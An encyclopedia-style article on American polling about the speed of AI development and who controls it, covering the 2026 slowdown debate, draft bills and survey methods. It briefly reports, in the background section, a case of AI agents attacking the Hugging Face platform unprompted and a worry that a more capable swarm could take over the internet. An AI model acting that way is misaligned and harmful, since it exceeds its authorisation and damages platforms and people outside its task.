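# Public preferences on the speed of AI development and who controls it

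## Background: the dispute over AI's speed and how polls measure opinion on it

Public preferences on the speed and control of artificial intelligence are ordinary people's views on how fast companies should make AI more capable and who should decide how they build and use it. Researchers measure these views mainly with surveys. A pace preference is a view on whether AI development should speed up, continue at its current pace, slow down, pause or stop. Questions about control concern the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time, built by a few developers), the governments that might regulate those companies, and international bodies that might one day do so. Many of these questions involve concentration of control, where a few companies, officials or states decide how the world builds and uses powerful AI.

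The debate over the speed of AI development reached a wide audience in September 2026, when the heads of several frontier AI companies asked for a slowdown and the U.S. president refused.

### Who wants AI slowed, and who does not

In the second week of that month, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) quotes his statement that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Days later, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and Amodei thought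 this could outpace anyone's ability to understand and control the results. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face unprompted. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the essay, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the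 brakes* (2026).

Amodei wrote that pacing allows training and technical progress to continue. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed a law that included speed limits but called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable."

Campaigners go further, though their demands differ. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) petitions the European Union for a temporary pause on dangerous systems until the companies can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, from the online creators of Team Human, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and in the US Senate Bernie Sanders has pushed for a forced pause and a ban on the most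 advanced systems. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) brings together a broader alliance, with signatories including Pause AI, ControlAI, American trade unions, a Christian leaders' congress and the Institute for Family Studies. A person who tells a pollster that AI should "slow down" might therefore agree with Amodei, or with Sanders, or have neither programme in mind.

President Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day. Speaking in Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for raising fears about things that would not happen, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. He cited competition with China, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI wins," and on September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. David Sacks, a former Trump official and technology investor, argued more generally that any country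 that slows down lets adversaries without such scruples catch up.

The Chinese government did not welcome the proposal either. A foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Chinese state media described the proposal as a way to contain China, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

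Trump and Amodei disagree less about China than their language suggests. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands, and he accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead allows. He thinks the United States can give up part of that lead for safety, while Trump does not want to give up any. Trump's refusal did not rule out all oversight. By Amodei's account in November, the White House had since taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, and its voluntary accord with AI companies recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators.

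Other critics object less to a slower pace than to the people who would set it. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said the plan would concentrate enormous power in Anthropic (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Karpf (2026), writing from a very different political position in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asked why the firm now winning that race should help police it. Someone can hold this objection and still want AI slowed, which is one reason polls on pace alone miss much of what people think.

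AI companies have been on more than one side of the dispute. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections. That total combines money from Anthropic, OpenAI's leaders and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so it does not measure spending against a slowdown. Some of the spending had a narrower aim. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that super PACs (groups that may spend without limit on elections) backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz sought to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them. By late October, such groups were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties, according to Sledge (2026)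 in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, a rival group, called the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But voters choose between candidates for many reasons, so researchers have to ask them what pace of AI development they prefer rather than infer it from election results.

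### From answers to a percentage

Pollsters cannot question all of the more than 250 million American adults, so they question one or two thousand and infer what the rest think. The reliability of that inference depends first on how those people came to be in the sample.

In a probability sample, each member of the population has a known chance of selection. A polling organisation might draw home addresses at random from a postal list, invite an adult from each household, and supply internet access to those who have none. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who have usually signed up online to answer surveys for small rewards. Opt-in polls are cheaper and faster, and much published polling uses them, but nobody knows how likely any given person was to join the panel. This problem could matter more than usual for questions about AI, because people who join online panels may be more comfortable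 with new technology than other people.

Poll results can also depend on who is surveyed. Some American polls cover all adults, some only registered voters, and some only "likely voters", whom pollsters identify by asking about past voting and interest in the coming election. Likely voters tend to be older and more educated than adults in general. Their opinions are more immediately useful to candidates, but a majority of likely voters may not be a majority of the public.

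No sample matches its population exactly, because some kinds of people answer more readily than others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting the answers of underrepresented groups more and those of overrepresented groups less. Suppose 60% of a country's adults lack a university degree, but only 40% of the people in a sample do. Each non-graduate in the sample then counts as 1.5 people (60 divided by 40), and each graduate as about 0.67 (40 divided by 60). If 70% of the non-graduates and 50% of the graduates in the sample want AI slowed, the raw figure is 58% and the weighted figure is 62%. The correction works only to the extent that the non-graduates who answered resemble those who did not.

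The margin of error describes how far a percentage might stray through the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of $n$ people in which a share $p$ gives some answer, the usual margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. If the pollster drew many samples in the same way and put this margin around each result, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true share. The margin is widest when opinion divides evenly. With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the square root is about 0.0158, and the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way. A pollster needs four times as many respondents to halve the margin.

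Weighting widens it, because the estimate now leans harder on fewer people. A common approximation, which the statistician Leslie Kish devised, replaces $n$ with an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example above the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,167, so the 1,000 respondents give roughly the precision of 857, and the margin grows from 3.1 to 3.3 points. Real polls weight on age, sex, race, region, education and often past vote all at once, and the weights vary more. If the effective size falls to 500, the margin is 4.4 points. (The approximation is rough. It ignores the precision a pollster gains when the groups she weights differ strongly in their answers.)

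That margin applies to a single percentage from the whole sample, but readers often apply it to other figures too. For a subgroup of 300 Republicans in a poll of 1,000, the margin before weighting is 5.7 points. The gap between two answers is also less certain than either answer alone. If 48% choose one option and 44% another, the margin on that 4-point lead is about 6 points. A change between two separate polls of 1,000 has to exceed about 4.4 points before chance becomes a poor explanation.

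A larger sample does not reduce most sources of polling error. The margin of error does not account for differences between the people who took part and those who refused or could not be reached. It also does not account for careless answers or for the effects of question wording and of the preceding questions. The formula assumes random selection, so it does not strictly apply to opt-in panels. Firms that report a margin for such polls rely on a model that assumes weighting has removed the differences between volunteers and everybody else.

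In AI polling, these other errors may well be the larger ones. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field using a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies and warned that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. A shorter piece by several of the same researchers, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), noted that small differences in terminology can produce vastly different answers, and that the United States had no comprehensive, long-running survey of attitudes to AI. Without one, readers comparing percentages from a year apart often cannot tell whether opinion or the question changed.

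### The forms a question can take

Most polls on AI's pace use one of a few formats, and a percentage means little until the reader knows which.

The simplest polling method is to have people rate a single proposal. A pollster might ask whether respondents support or oppose "slowing down the development of advanced AI", perhaps on a scale from strongly support to strongly oppose. The answers show whether people find an idea objectionable, but much less about whether they prefer it to the alternatives. Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes. The same person may support both a slowdown and staying ahead of China, because she never has to weigh one against the other.

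A forced-choice question asks respondents which of two statements comes closer to their view, for example that companies should develop AI more slowly to make it safe or that they should develop it quickly to gain its benefits. The result is easy to report, but the format pushes people who like the present pace, or who have never considered the matter, to pick a side unless the pollster lets them say they don't know.

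Poll questions with several options show how many people hold a middle position. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research offered American adults three descriptions of AI's development. 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The question measured opinion of AI's speed so far, but not what respondents want done about it. When the options are policies (continue, slow down, pause, stop), someone must also decide which to add together for the headline. If 30% choose "slow down" and 25% choose "pause", a writer could correctly report either a majority for slower AI or a large majority against a pause.

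Trade-off questions state a drawback of each option. For example, a pollster might ask whether people would accept a slowdown in AI development if it delayed new medicines or if another country took the lead. This is closer to the decision a government faces than a question about a slowdown alone. But the answers depend heavily on how the pollster describes the drawback. If she states as fact that China will overtake the United States, respondents are asked to answer on an assumption that experts dispute. Conjoint experiments extend this approach to several drawbacks at once by asking people to choose between packages of policies whose features vary at random.

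### Polls with a sponsor

Campaigns, companies and political groups all have reasons to commission polls on AI. A reputable polling firm will not invent answers for them, but the sponsor usually has a say in which subjects the poll covers, how the questions describe them and what respondents read beforehand, and it may decide which results to release. A group that wants a pause in AI development can ask about the danger of extinction just before it asks about the pause, and a company that opposes one can ask about cures for cancer first. An interested sponsor is a reason to examine a poll more closely but not enough to dismiss it, particularly when pollsters with no stake in the matter get similar answers to neutral questions.

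Readers can settle most doubts about a poll with three documents. The first is the exact questionnaire, including the answer options, question order and any introductory text. For example, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues mention a 2023 survey that gave American voters arguments for both national and international regulation before asking which they preferred. Someone who saw only the headline would not know that the result describes people who had just read those arguments.

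The full results come next. A sponsor can ask ten questions and publish only the three most favourable answers without lying, but the other seven may change a reader's conclusion, and so may a large share of "don't know" answers that a chart omits. Complete tables show the percentages for every question and the number of people each percentage is based on.

The last is a description of the sample: the population it was drawn from, whether respondents volunteered or were randomly selected, the interview dates, and the variables used for weighting. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body in the United States, expects its members to disclose these facts and who paid for the poll. The dates are especially important in polls about AI, because a poll from August 2026 and one from October may differ only because Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's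 reply happened in between.

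## How the speed of AI and the concentration of control affect each other

"Slowing AI" can mean slowing research (how quickly companies make more capable systems), release (how soon they sell or publish those systems) or adoption (how quickly people and businesses start using them). A company that withholds a finished model for a year slows its release, but its engineers may still use the model to build the next one. A hospital that bans chatbots slows adoption but not research. Some of the Americans who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast may have been thinking of new models, and others of a chatbot their employer had just installed.

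Control over AI can concentrate in a few companies, in a national government, or in one country that gets ahead of the others. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts about five frontier labs, so a few companies already hold much of that control. A government concentrates control when its officials gain the power to decide which models companies may train or sell. One country could hold most of the world's frontier AI even if dozens of its companies competed with each other. Reducing one kind of concentration often increases another, as when a president takes over decisions that five companies used to make.

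AI can spread faster while control over it becomes less concentrated. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its R1 model, so anyone with enough computing power could run and modify it. This spread capable AI faster and reduced American companies' control over it. The opposite happened in 2026, when the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model because of a security vulnerability. The controls slowed the model's spread and concentrated control over it. LawAI, a legal research institute, took no position on whether the decision was wise, but objected that officials had to act hastily, using powers not designed for frontier AI and giving the company no due process.

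### Why speed might concentrate control

One argument for slowing AI development is that speed concentrates control, because the leading developer pulls away from its rivals and public institutions adapt too slowly to restrain it.

Faster AI progress can increase a leader's advantage even if its followers stay the same number of months behind. Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability three months after the leader. At any moment, the leader is about 1.19 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year ($2^{3/12}$), and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month ($2^3$). Recursive self-improvement could also lengthen the delay, because the company with the best AI would have the best automated researchers.

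The main objection is that followers do not have to repeat the leader's work, because they can hire its staff, read its papers and train their own models on its models' answers. The delay may therefore shrink as progress speeds up. There is also no agreed scale for measuring whether one system is 8 times as capable as another. The arithmetic shows how a leader could pull away, but finding out whether one is doing so requires evidence about actual companies.

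In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that governments move slowly while AI advances quickly. He compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. AI models could barely program four years earlier, he writes, and now they produce most of the code at the leading AI companies. A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, gives his argument some support, because most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Lawmakers and the public also lack "meaningful insight into what these models can do", according to a September letter to Senate leaders from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allies including Consumer Reports.

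When AI progresses faster than legislatures can act, power may move from legislators to executive officials, as well as from governments to companies. For example, the Commerce Department could act against Fable without waiting for Congress, because an agency can issue an order under powers it already has.

### Why slowing might concentrate it instead

Many opponents of AI regulation believe the opposite, that slowing AI down concentrates control. They point out that to slow AI, a government has to require something of developers, such as a test, an audit or a licence. Much of the cost is the same for large and small companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, and a company with $50 million would spend 40%. Large companies can also afford lobbyists to shape the rules, and officials who grant licences can favour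 their friends and punish their critics.

Amodei became the main target of this argument in June 2026, when he proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance, and they did. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such rules to an approval process for generic drugs that brand-name drugmakers have designed to be too costly for their competitors. It quotes the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand's summary of Amodei's position: "please, dear legislators, ban my competition." OpenAI had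 already openly advocated licences for powerful models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Amodei answered that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that put frontier companies at a disadvantage. Legislators can do this by giving small developers lighter duties. The original FRONTIER Act, which two Republican representatives proposed in July 2026, set requirements in tiers by developer size, according to the Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the line between tiers is hard to draw well. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* examines a draft bill under which smaller developers would mainly have to publish a report with each release and disclose serious safety incidents within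 15 days. The review points out that a rich laboratory with no revenue yet, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, could qualify for this lighter treatment.

The same review remarks that nearly every developer is now either large or insignificant, which weakens the argument about competition. If the cost of computing power already keeps all but about five companies from the frontier, a licence for frontier models shuts out few additional rivals. The argument is stronger where rules also cover smaller companies that adapt or publish less advanced models. However, the worry that officials may abuse their discretion applies regardless of company size.

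### Rival states and open models

Another objection, from Trump and Sacks, is that control will pass to China if the United States slows down. That would happen only if China kept going at full speed, was close enough to overtake the United States during the slowdown, and gained real power over other countries by being ahead in AI. If the American lead is 12 months and a slowdown uses up 6 of them, the United States is still ahead, and frontier AI is less concentrated in one country than before. China takes the lead only if the slowdown uses up the whole American lead, which is why Amodei would limit a slowdown to the length of that lead.

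Critics of the argument mostly dispute that China would keep going regardless. They say an agreement might change its behaviour, especially if its leaders also fear losing control of AI. Sceptics of an agreement reply that AI has so much economic and military value that no government would keep to it without enforcement, and that nobody has a way to enforce it. Both sides are predicting how governments would behave in a situation with no close precedent. Polling cannot settle this dispute, but pollsters have asked Americans whether they would accept the risk of falling behind.

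Open release complicates these plans because it spreads control but makes AI harder to slow down. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, companies, universities and foreign governments can all use the model, users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A regulator who could have ordered one company to switch off a dangerous model would have to find every copy. According to the Washington Examiner article, Amodei told senators that open-source AI models are "going down a very dangerous path". The article presents restrictions on such models as part of his plan to shut out competitors.

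However, open release spreads control less than it may seem to. Many people can run a published model, but few can afford to train its successor, so the original developer still decides what to publish next. Published models help rival researchers, but they mainly affect how quickly AI is released and adopted. A government that wanted to slow frontier research would still need to deal with only a handful of companies.

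### Agreements among companies

Who gains power from a slowdown depends on how it comes about. If companies agree among themselves to slow down, the firms that sign the agreement decide how fast AI should advance, and smaller competitors, customers and legislators have no say.

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, but they argue that antitrust law forbids rivals to "substitute collective restraint for individual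 accountability" (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

A company may be unable to slow down alone. The plaintiffs cite a statement from July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which AI company employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If the employees are right, competition prevents companies from slowing down alone, which is the only kind of slowdown the plaintiffs would allow. More than 1,300 people signed the statement, including chief executives, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort, which would give governments a part in the decision. Amodei wanted the government to waive antitrust law for certain conversations about safety, but Altman said the companies need not wait for a waiver to begin.

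The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if the most powerful technology companies control its safety through "private self-serving agreements". His fear resembles Coxon's, and he is not enthusiastic about speed, but his concern about who would be in charge of a slowdown led him to sue over it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) left power with the companies without slowing them down. Trump signed it on September 29 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and independent board members should oversee the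 process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Two weeks earlier, ARI and its allies had asked the Senate for binding government standards, arguing that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. By early December, the White House had told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, so officials now have some influence over a promise that the companies made voluntarily.

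### Approval before release

If companies need government approval to release a model, officials can block the release. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills before Congress that would give the government some power of this kind. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do | Limits on the pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan, revised version) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | No direct limits |
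| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that a company needs to release an advanced model | No direct limits |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Limits on the growth of capabilities |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which answers to the president. None would override stronger state laws, so states would keep some power. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

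A veto gives officials little control if they cannot judge the models themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement is binding only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Without them, officials have to rely on what others tell them. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting an earlier FRONTIER draft, argues for licensed private testers because the science of testing does not exist yet and a few small organisations do the best independent work. But it admits that these organisations depend on whatever access they can negotiate, which gives the companies power over their own testers. The institute suggests that with only about five laboratories to test, the government might work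 faster and more independently than private testers. Judges would also have shared control under the earlier draft, because an attorney general would have had to ask a court to block a model.

Officials already have some of this power without any of the bills. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the Trump administration now handles releases, and the Commerce Department restricted Fable without a new law. A statute that required officials to give reasons and let companies appeal could protect companies better against abuse of this power, even if it gave officials more of it. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process along with strong oversight.

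Requiring approval only before release can also slow release while concentrating control in the company. If the company can use an unapproved model internally, it gains an advantage that its customers and smaller competitors have to wait for. The SAFE AI Act would reduce this problem by requiring tests before internal use as well.

### Limits on research and international agreements

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three bills that would directly slow research. It would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what they put into development, and to maintain human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Officials would then have power over a laboratory's research as well as its results, and they would need detailed knowledge of each company's work to use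 that power. A more modest bill from Representative Whitesides would have CAISI monitor how far AI systems improve themselves and let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures.

Limits that slow AI development can protect the leading company's position or erode it, depending on their design. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and its rival scores 50. If CAISI lets each score grow by up to 20% a year, they can reach 120 and 60 after one year, and the leader's score stays twice as high for as long as both grow at the maximum rate. If CAISI instead caps every company's score at 120, the rival can eventually catch up.

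An international agreement to slow AI would give the most power to the governments that negotiate it, above all the United States and China, and to whoever inspects the data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, argues in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that restraining American developers is not enough, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. It sees domestic regulation as a possible foundation for international coordination. A government can keep a promise to slow AI only if it can make its own companies comply, so an international agreement would probably also give each government more power over its own companies.

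An AI slowdown might make countries without frontier companies safer but deny them the chance to catch up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five states that had already tested nuclear weapons and barred all other members from acquiring them. An AI treaty that froze capabilities at their present level could similarly preserve one country's lead, whereas a common ceiling would let others catch up.

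### Two preferences, two questions

A person who wants AI to slow down may favor an agreement between companies, government licensing or an international treaty, and strongly oppose the other two. Other people may want rapid progress but with open models or even public ownership, so that no small group of executives controls the results. Preferences about speed and concentration are separate, so an answer about one does not measure the other.

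Pollsters also cannot work out how many people hold two views from separate polls on each. Suppose 65% of adults in one poll want slower AI, and 60% in another want AI companies to have less control. If both figures are accurate, the share of adults who hold both views could be anywhere from 25% (65 + 60 − 100) to 60%. To find the actual share, pollsters have to ask the same people both questions. To learn which aim matters more to those people, pollsters have to ask them to choose between the two.

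## Whether people want AI to slow down, pause or stop

News reports often merge four different views about the pace of AI: that it is moving too fast, that companies should slow it down, that they should pause it until some condition is met, and that they should stop it altogether. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want companies to slow down, or might want schools, employers and courts to adapt faster.

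In most American polls, about two-thirds of people say that AI is moving too fast, and about as many support a pause, which is a far more drastic step. If supporting a pause were just a stronger version of the view that AI is moving too fast, fewer people should support one.

### How many think AI is moving too fast

The best recent figure comes from an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that AP-NORC interviewed a probability sample of 2,140 people on September 24–28, 2026, about two weeks after Amodei's essay and Trump's reply. The margin of error was 2.9 points, so sampling error cannot explain the majority.

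Earlier polls in 2026 gave similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63%, from its February survey of 5,119 adults. YouGov's polls for The Economist found 71% in May (YouGov, 2026) and 63% in late July, the latter among 1,559 adult citizens from its opt-in panel.

Opinion may not have changed at all between YouGov's May and July polls, even though the share giving the most common answer fell eight points in eleven weeks. The three answers add up to 100% in May but only 89% in July, so 11% of people in July must have said something else, most likely that they were not sure. Among the other 89%, the answers divide 71%, 27% and 2%, exactly as in May. The last column of the table shows each poll's figures after the same adjustment.

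| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | "Too fast" among people who chose one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov, July 25–27 | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

The adjustment assumes that unsure people, if they had to choose, would split between the answers in the same proportions as everyone else, which may be wrong. Still, most of the apparent movement between May and July disappears after the adjustment, and there is no sign that the share saying "too fast" rose during 2026. AP-NORC's 8% for "too slow" is four times the figure in the other polls. AP-NORC asked specifically about AI in the United States, and Trump had just spent two weeks warning about China, so some people may have been comparing the two countries.

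Polls of voters have found smaller shares saying that AI is moving too fast. The figure was 59% in a January Fox News poll, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and only half in a poll that *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September.

The best available evidence on longer trends concerns people's general mood about AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites YouGov polling in which negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. But Gallup (2026) found no steady decline in trust that businesses will use AI responsibly. In 2026, 27% of Americans had "a lot" or "some"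 trust, down from 31% in 2025 but somewhat more than in 2023 and 2024.

Quinnipiac also asked 1,397 adults about the pace of AI development, and 51% said it was faster than they had expected. People who welcome that pace could give the same answer, so the result doesn't show that 51% want AI to slow down.

### Slower, paused or stopped

The most recent evidence on whether people want companies to slow AI down is CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, 2026. It found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This is the most useful single result on the subject because CBS does not campaign for either option, and because asking whether AI is moving "too fast" doesn't separate people who want to slow it from people who want to stop it.

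An older and more widely quoted figure comes from the Axios Harris poll of May 2025. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", even if this delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly, even if this led to mistakes. Although each option mentions a drawback, few people would choose mistakes over getting something right, whatever they thought of the pace of research. Someone tired of unreliable chatbots could answer "slowly" and mean only that companies should test their products properly. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters chose a careful approach over rapid advancement in a Fox News poll in December 2025.

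Pollsters have asked about pauses since at least April 2023, when Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults about one. The clearest recent question is in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025). Between July 30 and August 4, 2025, Verasight told 1,509 American adults that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on developing AI "that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place". 67% were in favour (36% strongly, 31% somewhat), 16% were opposed (5% strongly, 11% somewhat) and 17% were unsure.

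Verasight paid for the poll itself and published the whole question, but the wording probably raised support for the pause. People heard that experts had proposed it, but not that other experts disagreed. The condition for ending the pause was also regulation, which is popular. When YouGov polled 1,099 adult citizens in spring 2026, 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. Some of the 67% who supported the pause in Verasight's poll may have seen it as a way to get regulations.

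Polls with other conditions give similar totals. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which had called for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments in 2023, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) concerns a bill that would combine a pause with a ban on superintelligence. Congress could end Verasight's pause in a year by passing stronger regulations, while a pause until advanced AI is proven safe might never end. If people were weighing these terms, support should vary more. The similarity suggests that many respondents were endorsing caution in general, although the polls also differ in date and sample, which could have offset the effect of the terms.

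Judging by the CBS result, only a minority of people seem to want AI stopped altogether. Just before the midterm elections, however, over half of the American voters in one study opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). These results are compatible, because a voter can want better medical software and safer cars but not want anyone to build a machine far more capable than people. On this evidence, ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligent AI has more public support than an end to all AI development would, though campaigners and their critics sometimes describe the ban as "stopping AI".

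### Differences by party, age and sex

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that AI is moving too fast, but the size of the gap varies. It was 9 points in YouGov's May poll (77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans), 12 points in its July poll (68% and 56%) and 22 points in AP-NORC's September poll (76% and 54%).

One explanation is that Trump's mid-September attack on the slowdown moved his supporters. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a YouGov poll from September 18–21 that fits this explanation, with 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. But the September questions differ from the earlier ones, and pollsters differ in how they classify independents who lean towards a party. To show that Trump changed anyone's mind, the same firm would need to have asked the same question before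 and after his speech. A narrow majority of Republicans still disagreed with him about the pace.

Polls give conflicting results on age. In YouGov's May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over said "too fast", against 64% of those under 30. The oldest respondents were also the most cautious in the Axios Harris poll. *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (AURN News, 2025) reports that 91% of baby boomers wanted companies to go slowly, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 in AP-NORC's poll. Young people may have become more worried over the summer of 2026, or older people who volunteer for online panels may differ from those whom AP-NORC recruits. Until several polls agree, there isn't good evidence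 that the wish for slower AI is particular to the old or the young.

Women seem more uneasy about AI than men. In Quinnipiac's poll, 56% of women and 45% of men said that AI was moving faster than they expected, and 44% of women were very concerned about it, compared with 32% of men. Neither question measures whether people want slower development, but the Fox News poll on careful development found more support for it among women than men.

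### What people may mean by "too fast"

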